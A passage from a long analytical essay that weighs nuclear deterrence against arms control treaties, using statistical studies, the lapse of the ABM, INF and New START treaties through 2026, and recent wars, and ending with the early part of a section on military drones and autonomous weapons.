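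There are too few cases to treat "not significantly less likely" as "no less likely". Eight states had nuclear weapons in 2000, which makes 28 pairs, but most of these, such as Britain and France, had no reason to fight. The serious rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia); the United States and China; the Soviet Union and China; India and Pakistan; and India and China. If we count from the year when the second state in each pair had openly tested a bomb, these five pairs had been nuclear rivals for about 125 years in total by 2000. If each pair had a 1% chance of war every year and nuclear weapons made no difference, there would still be a 28% chance of no war at all. If nuclear weapons halved the risk, that chance would be 53%. A record without wars is therefore only weak evidence that nuclear weapons have a large effect rather than none.

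A single borderline case can also change the result. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the number of soldiers killed was close to the 1,000 needed to count the conflict as a war.

Governments that expect trouble are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which makes the weapons look dangerous. But they can also look like a cause of peace, because most nuclear states are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway. Bell and Miller mention both points, and the second is close to Mueller's argument that the superpowers would have kept the peace without the bomb. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) tried to correct for two selection effects of this kind, using all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence, but crises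 were about as common as before. This is better evidence of deterrence than the comparison of nuclear pairs because it includes many more cases, though it depends on the corrections being right.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Bell and Miller analyzed almost every pair of states together, including pairs that differ in unmeasured ways. When a later re-analysis allowed for such differences, a deterrent effect reappeared, and the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners weakened.

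*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) argues that earlier results were mixed because researchers had left out indirect conflict, in which states fight through proxies. After adding it to the data, Atwell and Logan found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight each other this way. That fits the Cold War well, though the superpowers might have backed opposite sides in civil wars even without nuclear weapons.

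In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) objects to treating all pairs of nuclear-armed states alike. In Trager's model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side would be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons, because both sides know that a conventional war could turn nuclear. When both have secure second-strike forces, that temptation disappears and conventional war becomes less frightening. If this is right, the kind of arms control that Schelling wanted could make smaller wars more likely, as he and Halperin had conceded.

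Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons give states bargaining leverage, which matters more for arming. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to give something up, and found that nuclear states did no better than others. Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. His 52 observations came from just 20 crises, many of which involved the United States when it was also far stronger in other ways. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, governments that built thousands of extra warheads for leverage mostly wasted their money, though governments that believed what Kroenig later argued would have built them anyway.

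### Whether the long peace is a real change

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war between great powers has become much rarer as part of a wider decline in violence. By his count, no two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. The historian John Lewis Gaddis had already called this period the long peace. Pinker gives more credit to trade, democracy and changing attitudes than to nuclear weapons, so he could be right about the peace even if deterrence did little to cause it.

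A long gap between large wars could also occur by chance. Wars vary so much in size that averages mean little. About half the wars between states since the 1820s killed fewer than 8,000 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who began the statistical study of war, suggested that an unchanging process could produce many small wars and a few enormous ones.

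Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested that idea in 2018 using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He simulated many alternative histories, assuming that neither the rate at which wars started nor the spread of their sizes had ever changed. Quiet periods like the one after 1945 turned up often. In the real data, 19 of the largest quarter of wars began in the 117 years to the end of 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began in the next 64 years, or one every 12.8. Chance could explain this drop. The 24 large wars in 181 years average out to 8.5 per 64 years, and if wars started at random at that rate, a 64-year period would have five or fewer about 15% of the time. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant change.

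Something may still have changed in 1945, because large wars are so rare that even a substantial fall in the risk would take a long time to show up in the data. An analysis of the same battle-death figures on a University of Oslo statistics blog gave partly different results. The statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort told PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, that Clauset had tested only whether a change came in 1945. They analysed the 51 largest wars without fixing the year in advance. In the version they published with a colleague in 2020, the most likely turning point was 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly.

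Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, also found more evidence of a change when they moved the dividing line to 1950, which puts the Korean War in the earlier period. Measuring deaths as a share of world population also helped them find evidence of a change. That measure is sensible for estimating one person's risk of dying in a war, but it is an odd measure of how peaceful governments are, because a war counts for less if more people are born in countries that have nothing to do with it.

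In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states close or powerful enough to fight. This rate did not fall during the Cold War but fell by about half after it ended. He saw no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. Braumoeller tried several measures of warlikeness and discussed at least four of them with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

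The timing counts against the claim that nuclear weapons made states generally more peaceful, because both superpowers had large arsenals by 1960. It counts less against the narrower claim that the weapons prevented war between the superpowers. The data on uses of force include minor incidents such as seizing fishing boats, and the stability-instability paradox predicts many of these.

None of these datasets includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 or a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. If deterrence makes wars rarer but the worst one far deadlier, a count of past battle deaths would show only the first effect until that war happened.

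### Arms races and war

*Myths About War and Violence* (Gleditsch, 2016) explains that the American editor Norman Cousins invented the figure of 1,656 arms races since 650 BC, of which 16 ended in economic collapse and the rest in war. Cousins made up the numbers for a newspaper article in the early 1950s, which he called an "imaginary experiment" and credited to a Norwegian named Dr Storhjerne, or "Dr Brainy". Military magazines and peace campaigners later missed the joke and repeated the numbers as fact.

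The figure has also changed as it has spread. One version has 1,587 arms races, all but ten of them ending in war, while O'Neill (2014), in *Policy folklists and evolutionary theory*, records another with 1,696. The same list often includes 8,397 peace treaties that supposedly lasted two years on average. Two Dutch researchers traced the treaty figure to an eccentric tract published in Paris in 1864, and O'Neill found more than 800 works that repeat these or related numbers. Researchers have debunked the story several times since 1962, including in RAND's *The great statistics of wars "hoax"*. It is not based on data, and nobody could collect the data, because there are no records of most ancient wars, let alone of how fast each side was arming.

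In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each one, he multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending. A high score was supposed to mean that both were arming quickly. Wallace found that 82% of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 4% of the others, and suggested that the result mattered for the debate over SALT II.

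Critics objected that Wallace never published his scores, that others could not reproduce them, and that one state arming very fast could raise a score even if the other was doing little. He also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war, including the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when both had already been fighting for years. Those pairs supplied most of his evidence. When Paul Diehl recoded the cases in 1983, the difference was small enough to be chance.

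Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in each combination, and remained after Sample removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. The table gives one of these results, using Diehl's measure of an arms race.

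| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

A more recent count of 2,324 confrontations between rivals gives similar proportions, 21% and 8%, although its measure of military build-ups is still provisional.

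These figures do not show that arms races cause wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two states with a bitter territorial dispute are more likely both to arm and to fight, so the dispute could cause both the arms race and the war. Later studies that controlled for rivalry and territorial disputes differed on how much of the link remained.

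Studying only disputes can also make deterrence look less successful than it was, because an arms race that frightens both sides into avoiding disputes never enters the data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison dealt with this in 2005 by first identifying arms races between rivals and then checking what followed. They still found that both disputes and wars were more likely after an arms race. But only 13 of 79 wars between 1816 and 1992 followed an arms race, so preventing every arms race would not have prevented most wars, even if the arms races caused all 13.

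None of these studies supports the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace. But Sample's later work suggests that the link between arms races and war weakened after 1945, possibly because of nuclear weapons. If so, the cost of war may have made arms races less dangerous without stopping them.

### Making war costlier

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) tested the idea behind deterrence more directly, partly by checking whether military spending made war deadlier across 161 countries over 75 years. When the countries in a conflict together spent 12% more, about the average yearly change for a country, annual battle deaths rose by 1.8%. A country that itself spent 12% more lost 3.4% fewer soldiers.

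The effect on peace was much smaller than deterrence theory predicts. A 12% rise in a country's military spending had no clear effect on its risk of conflict in the next few years, and was associated with a fall of about 2% ten years later. For a country with the average risk in the data, 26% a year, that is a fall to about 25.5%. Nearly all of the fall was in conflicts with rebels and other groups inside the country. Benmelech and Monteiro write in their summary that spending also reduces conflict between pairs of states, but they found no significant effect on direct fighting between them. The reduction appeared only when they included indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies, and that analysis included only 61 conflicts.

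Benmelech and Monteiro suspect that conflict responds so little to its cost because a country at war one year is likely to be at war the next. They also admit that governments often spend more because they expect a war, which would make military spending seem to do less for peace than it does. For nuclear deterrence, the scale of the cost matters more, because we can learn little from a 1.8% rise in battle deaths about how governments behave when war could destroy all their large cities.

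### Treaties that restrain and treaties that sort

Most arms control treaties have too few members for this kind of analysis. The main exception is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Very few of the members that joined without nuclear weapons have built them. By itself, this is weak evidence that the treaty works, because a government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining. India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted to keep the option, never joined. Membership might therefore only reflect what states already intended to do.

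Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the two explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's willingness to accept treaty commitments from its record of joining treaties, and accounted for this when comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. States that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so sorting does not seem to explain the whole difference.

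This is probably the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty changes what states do, but it has two weaknesses. First, a government's general willingness to join treaties may be a poor guide to whether it secretly plans to build a nuclear bomb. Second, fewer than twenty countries have ever seriously tried to build one, and almost every country now belongs to the treaty, so there are few cases to compare.

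The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of deterrence. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to give up a weapons programme and had troops there to protect it from North Korea. American protection reduced its need for a bomb, and the treaty added a formal commitment and inspections. A statistical model that attributed South Korea's restraint to the treaty alone would exaggerate the treaty's effect, while a theory of deterrence that considered only the troops would overstate their role.

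Treaties about conduct in war provide more cases. In 2007 James Morrow compared how well states in twentieth-century wars had followed rules on matters such as prisoners, bombing and poison gas. He found that each side's compliance depended heavily on the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Britain and Germany fit this pattern in the Second World War, when neither used gas against the other.

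We can learn much less from statistics about treaties that limit how much rivals arm. Coe and Dalton (2023) note that international efforts to limit arming comprehensively are rare, and find them only among the major powers between the world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. The rivalries in Coe and Vaynman's study may account for almost 40% of all military spending in two centuries, but they are only a handful of cases. Total spending is also a poor measure of success, because rivals can move money to weapons that a treaty does not limit, as they did after the Washington treaty and SALT I. A treaty can therefore stop a particular contest without reducing total spending, and even a treaty that does reduce spending may not make anyone safer.

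### Deterrence or treaties

These studies were not designed to compare deterrence with treaties. Most count wars, so even perfect evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war would not show that they limit arming. Military budgets are also hard to interpret. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, world military spending rose from the 1950s to the late 1980s, while its share of economic output fell. The falling share does not show that the cost of war limited arming, because economies were growing quickly and governments could buy more weapons every year while spending a smaller part of their income on them. Differences in the size and wealth of economies account for 81% of the variation in military spending, which mostly means that big, rich countries spend more.

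A fair comparison would need rivals that were equally afraid of war, some with limits on their weapons and some without. Among the five pairs of nuclear rivals, only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to limit the size of their long-range nuclear forces. They also built far more nuclear weapons than any other country. A simple regression would therefore find that arms control treaties are associated with large arsenals, though the two governments negotiated largely because their arsenals were already large.

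## 2002 to 2026: nuclear rivalry as the treaties ended

The United States and Russia have since come closer to a fair comparison. A treaty limited their long-range nuclear weapons until 5 February 2026. None has since, although a nuclear war would still be as ruinous for both. Only ten months have passed, and the war in Ukraine has changed much else between them. But their other treaties ended earlier, one at a time, so the effects have had longer to appear.

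### Missile defence after 2002

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left the following June. Bush wanted to be able to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, but the treaty prohibited even a thin nationwide defence. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In May 2002 the two presidents signed a new treaty to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. For several years the ABM Treaty looked unnecessary. The United States eventually installed 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack, and both arsenals kept shrinking.

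Russia responded to the American withdrawal by abandoning START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to get past missile defences, including Avangard, a warhead that glides and turns on its way to the target, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He blamed the withdrawal for these weapons, but he probably exaggerated the link, since Soviet engineers were already working on gliding warheads in the 1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that Burevestnik flew a claimed 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, and is probably still years from deployment.

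In 2025 the Trump administration began planning Golden Dome, a shield for the entire United States that would include weapons in space. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls such a shield incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited it. The end of that treaty may therefore have its greatest effect more than twenty years later, which is a reason not to judge the end of New START too quickly.

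### The return of intermediate-range missiles

In 2014 American officials accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, once both sides had finished destroying their missiles, so inspectors could not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. Trachtenberg attributes the withdrawal to the Russian violation, but some American officials also wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built most of its missile force in the banned range.

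Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such weapons to the Philippines. Russia offered not to deploy its own missiles if NATO did the same, then dropped the offer in August 2025. By then it had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. It is now building a base for the Oreshnik in Belarus. Both countries built the type of missile they had given up in 1987 even though they could already destroy each other with long-range missiles.

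### How New START ended

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, took effect in 2011. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts it as the eighth agreement since 1972 to limit American and Soviet or Russian strategic forces. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The 800-launcher limit was meant to prevent breakout, since a country with hundreds of spare launchers could have armed them quickly. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

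Verification of New START broke down years before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington was seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States stopped sharing its data in response.

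Russia seems largely to have kept that promise. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. From its own monitoring, the US State Department later found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit slightly during parts of 2024. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are inside a missile, so the United States would probably have become less confident in such judgements as more time passed since the last inspections.

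In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but he wanted a new treaty that included China, and his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

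Lavrov was describing tacit restraint based on a numerical limit, which Schelling thought rivals could hardly manage without discussion. Russia and the United States could try it in 2026 because negotiators had already chosen the number and both countries had planned their forces around it. An expired treaty can be useful in this way for a while, but it becomes less so as the forces change and nobody can check them.

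### What has changed since the expiry

Kristensen and Korda estimate what the three largest nuclear powers had just before the treaty ended:

| | Deployed warheads, January 2025 | Deployed warheads, January 2026 | All usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 1,718 | 1,796 | 4,400 |
| China | 24 | 34 | 620 |

These totals are higher than the treaty's count because they include weapons stored at bomber bases and, for the United States, tactical bombs in Europe. American missiles carried about 1,370 warheads, so even counting its bombers, the United States was more than 100 below the limit. Russian missiles carried about 1,596, slightly above the limit, though the estimate is too rough to prove a violation. The institute's figure for deployed Russian warheads has risen by 13% since 2022, when the treaty was still in force. Much of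 the latest rise reflects revised estimates rather than new deployments.

The United States and Russia could add warheads to their existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put up to 400 more warheads on its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 more on its submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Loading the submarines would take many months, but either country could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. If both loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed forces could nearly double.

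By early December 2026 neither government had announced such an increase. In February the US Air Force said it was ready to add warheads to its missiles if ordered, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported the same month that the navy had begun loading extra missiles onto some submarines. That report was probably wrong, or at least premature. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article by a naval officer, still gives each submarine 20 usable tubes, the number left after the United States disabled four on each to comply with New START.

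Most of the build-up that people now associate with the end of New START began earlier, and the treaty would not have stopped it:

| Development | When it began | Would New START have limited it? |
|---|---|---|
| New American land-based missiles, submarines and bombers | 2010s | Only the total deployed |
| Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo | Before 2018 | Not clearly |
| American nuclear cruise missile for submarines | 2018 | No |
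| China's expansion | About 2020 | No, China was not a party |
| Golden Dome | 2025 | No |
| Reopening disabled American submarine tubes | Congress approved $62 million in July 2025 | Yes |
| More warheads on existing missiles | Possible since February 2026 | Yes |

Delays and costs have so far held back the United States and Russia more than fear of war has. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget. Russia's largest new missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late and failed another test in 2025. The next American submarines will together have 192 missile tubes, compared with 280 usable ones today, because the navy designed them when it expected treaty limits to last. Factories eventually overcome such delays, however, and adding stored warheads to existing missiles requires almost no manufacturing. Both points weaken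 the case for concluding, as Churchill did in 1927, that economic circumstances are the real limit.

Spending is hard to compare because Russia and China publish so little about theirs. The campaign group ICAN estimated that nuclear weapons cost the United States about $57 billion in 2024, China $12.5 billion and Russia $8 billion. Before New START expired, the Congressional Budget Office expected American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over the ten years from 2025. If the United States now exceeds the treaty's limits, that will add to the cost.

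### China without a treaty

From its first nuclear test in 1964 until about 2020, China kept at most a few hundred warheads, though no treaty limited the number and the superpowers built tens of thousands. Chinese leaders seem to have thought that a small force able to retaliate was enough. China's restraint is the best evidence from the nuclear age for the claim that deterrence makes treaties unnecessary.

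China then changed course and expanded its nuclear stockpile. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. Independent researchers put the 2020 figure at about 320, so the stockpile may have doubled rather than tripled. Rubio also expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add about 95 a year, but Kristensen and Korda think it added only about 20 in 2025. A stockpile of 1,000 would still be about a quarter the size of the present American or Russian one.

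Much of the expansion looks designed to make sure China could retaliate. China has built about 320 silos in three large fields, and the Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them contain missiles. It has also launched satellites that could detect an attack within 90 seconds, which might let its leaders fire before the warheads arrived. It does not seem to have put multiple warheads on those missiles, as one might expect if it wanted the largest possible force quickly. Better American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could explain why China no longer trusts a small arsenal. But a safer arsenal would also help a government that wanted to take more risks over Taiwan, so the silos alone don't show which motive China has.

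The silos also give American planners a reason to want more weapons. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the total New START allowed the United States to deploy. If the United States adds warheads, Russia may match them, and China may decide to build more silos in response. China's earlier restraint offered no protection against this because it depended on a judgement that Chinese leaders could change without telling anyone.

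### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, they set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing arms. The declaration contains no limits on weapons and no means of verification. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

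The three leaders agreed about the cost of war while modernising their arsenals. Their countries, with Britain and France, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. American planning also does not fit that agreement well. In August the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) described a shift towards accepting limited nuclear war, and the administration is considering new tactical weapons. Supporters say that a small nuclear response would be a more credible threat than a huge one, and so would deter a small attack.

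Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The 2022 statement had at least mentioned disarmament as a goal. The five powers have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

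Trachtenberg thinks Russia and China want to overturn the status quo, so he would expect such negotiations to fail. He favours talking to both but warns against turning the talks into negotiations. He also points out that the Soviet arsenal of weapons able to destroy American missiles grew most after the ABM Treaty.

China's refusal to negotiate fits his argument, but a simpler explanation is that China is too far behind to accept a freeze. A freeze now would leave it with a stockpile one-sixth the size of the usable American one. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was similarly far behind, and accepted limits in 1972, after it had caught up. China might do the same, but waiting for it to catch up would be a dangerous way to get a treaty, and Kimball's freeze does not solve this problem.

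Russia fits Trachtenberg's argument less well. It was closer to the warhead limit than the United States was, yet it offered to keep the limit. Russia gave up little by offering this, since its factories were busy with the war and the United States had more room to add warheads, but arms control normally relies on a shared interest in avoiding an expensive race. The larger obstacle to arms control is that Russian officials now refuse to discuss nuclear weapons separately from the rest of the relationship with the United States. Russia wants political concessions, probably over Ukraine, much as Germany asked Britain for a promise of neutrality in 1912.

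In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) attributes the lack of progress partly to leaders seeing little harm in having no agreement, since nothing as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis has happened recently. A government that seems eager for a treaty also encourages its rival to demand more concessions. The longer nuclear weapons go unused, Weisiger argues, the harder it becomes to create the concern that drove earlier negotiators. If so, successful deterrence gradually removes one of the main motives for arms control.

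### India and Pakistan

No nuclear war has followed the end of the treaties, but other wars have become more common. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024. Four of the six involved at least one nuclear-armed state, and one of those four was between two nuclear-armed states, India and Pakistan.

India and Pakistan had already fought in 1999, when Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil, above a road that supplied Indian troops. India attacked them with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government forbade its forces to cross the line, even though this made the positions much harder to retake. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. Fear of escalation probably helped keep the fighting in one small area, though India also gained foreign support by holding back.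 That fear did not stop Pakistan from starting the conflict, and it may have led Pakistani planners to think India would not dare to respond.

By 2025 India was willing to go much further. In April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps, some of them in Pakistan's most populous province. The two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, until a ceasefire on 10 May. Kristensen and Korda note that India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

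Nuclear weapons may well have kept both conflicts short of a full-scale war. But by 2025 India no longer observed the limits it had kept to in 1999, and each crisis that ends safely may persuade both governments that they can risk more in the next one. Fear of nuclear war has not limited their arsenals either. India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170, and both are working on missiles with multiple warheads. A treaty between the two would be difficult because India is also building long-range missiles with China in mind. They did sign a more modest agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of those facilities every January.

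### Ukraine

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so Russia's arsenal did nothing to prevent the war, but it did affect how other countries responded. NATO governments refused to send troops to fight or to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and President Joe Biden said that a direct clash with Russia would be a third world war. Russia has avoided bombing the depots in Poland through which many of the weapons sent to Ukraine pass. These are simple limits of the kind Schelling described. Fear of nuclear war is not the only explanation, since Biden had ruled out sending American troops even before the invasion, and many voters would have opposed it anyway.

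Nuclear threats did less to limit the supply of weapons to Ukraine. *Russia flaunts doomsday weapons to curb Western support for Ukraine* (Defense News, 2024) describes Putin's repeated threats. They probably contributed to long delays, but Western governments eventually sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and in November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Each step was only slightly larger than the one before, so Russia never faced one that seemed worth a nuclear war. The lack of a clear line had also allowed bombing to spread in 1940.

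Fear of nuclear retaliation did not restrain Ukraine much either. Its army occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones attacked bases for Russia's nuclear bombers, helping to reduce the fleet from about 67 to 60. Russia had published a doctrine widening the conditions for using nuclear weapons only months before the drone attack, but it did not use any. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and a nuclear strike would have gained Russia little militarily while alienating China and India.

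The war has also killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and it was still going on when the three leaders met in Shenzhen. At most, fear of escalation kept it from becoming a war between nuclear powers.

### Landmines on Russia's border

The invasion also led some of Russia's neighbours to leave the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines mainly because they go on killing civilians long after a war ends. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not allow a country at war to leave.

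All five belong to NATO, so American, British and French nuclear weapons help to protect them, but they evidently did not think this was enough. The threat of punishment might not stop a quick seizure of territory near the border, or their allies might hesitate to carry it out. Mines would slow the attackers whatever the allies decided. The five countries therefore gave up an arms limit to add deterrence by denial.

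The convention was also vulnerable to such a threat because, unlike New START, it did not bind both rivals. Russia never joined it and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, so its neighbours could not expect Russia to match their restraint. Yet Norway, which also belongs to NATO and borders Russia, stayed in the convention. Its short, remote Arctic frontier may have made that choice easier, but the Norwegian government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere.

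## Military AI: cheaper fighting, harder inspection and the search for rules

A landmine is a primitive autonomous weapon because it explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone approving the attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot chooses the target.

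AI can help a weapon distinguish between targets that would all set off a mine. Armed forces are also using or developing AI to find targets in surveillance images, break into computer networks and advise commanders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. AI would sort the information so that commanders could decide sooner. The plan also covers the communications used to control nuclear forces.

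Deterrence works best when an attacker expects heavy losses and the defender would have time to respond, still have weapons after an attack, and know whom to punish. It also helps if both sides can judge each other's strength before they fight. AI could affect all of these conditions, but losses are the only one for which there is much evidence from a real war.

### What drones have done to the cost of war

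Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. In January 2026 Latvian intelligence attributed 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides to them, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October, and accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian losses in September, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The ministry says it has video of every hit, but it belongs to a government at war. Ukrainian units also have a reason to overcount, because they earn points for verified hits and can exchange them for equipment.

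Machines can reduce casualties for the side that uses them. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes that autonomous weapons could make up for a shortage of soldiers. If they are cheap, an army can also afford to lose them, unlike fighter jets. Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, increasingly holds its front line with machines, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026).

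The province example shows why cheaper fighting could be dangerous. When war cost 15, a state needed a chance of winning above 65% before it would fight to change an equal split. If machines cut that cost to 5, any chance above 55% is enough. In Fearon's 2018 model, states also need more weapons to keep the peace when war is cheaper.

The war in Ukraine still causes heavy losses, however, because each side's drones protect its own soldiers but kill the other's. Drones can hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. The Latvian report concludes that drones make the war more dynamic at the tactical level but make a strategic breakthrough less likely. This is close to what Bloch expected of the rifle. So far drones seem to have strengthened deterrence by denial, since a government that has watched this war should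 expect less from an invasion. But Russia is still attacking despite its enormous losses.

People pilot most of these drones for at least part of the flight, and public information often doesn't show how much a person controlled a particular attack. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence about cheap unmanned weapons but much weaker evidence about autonomy. Both sides can also make drones by the million. An army that used them against an enemy with none might keep nearly all of the saving, much as Italy could use gas in Ethiopia without fear of a gas attack in return.

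### Speed, survival and blame

Breakout could become faster. Ukraine's procurement agency ordered four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026). Software can spread faster than factories can build drones, and in principle an update could turn thousands of remotely piloted drones into autonomous ones overnight.

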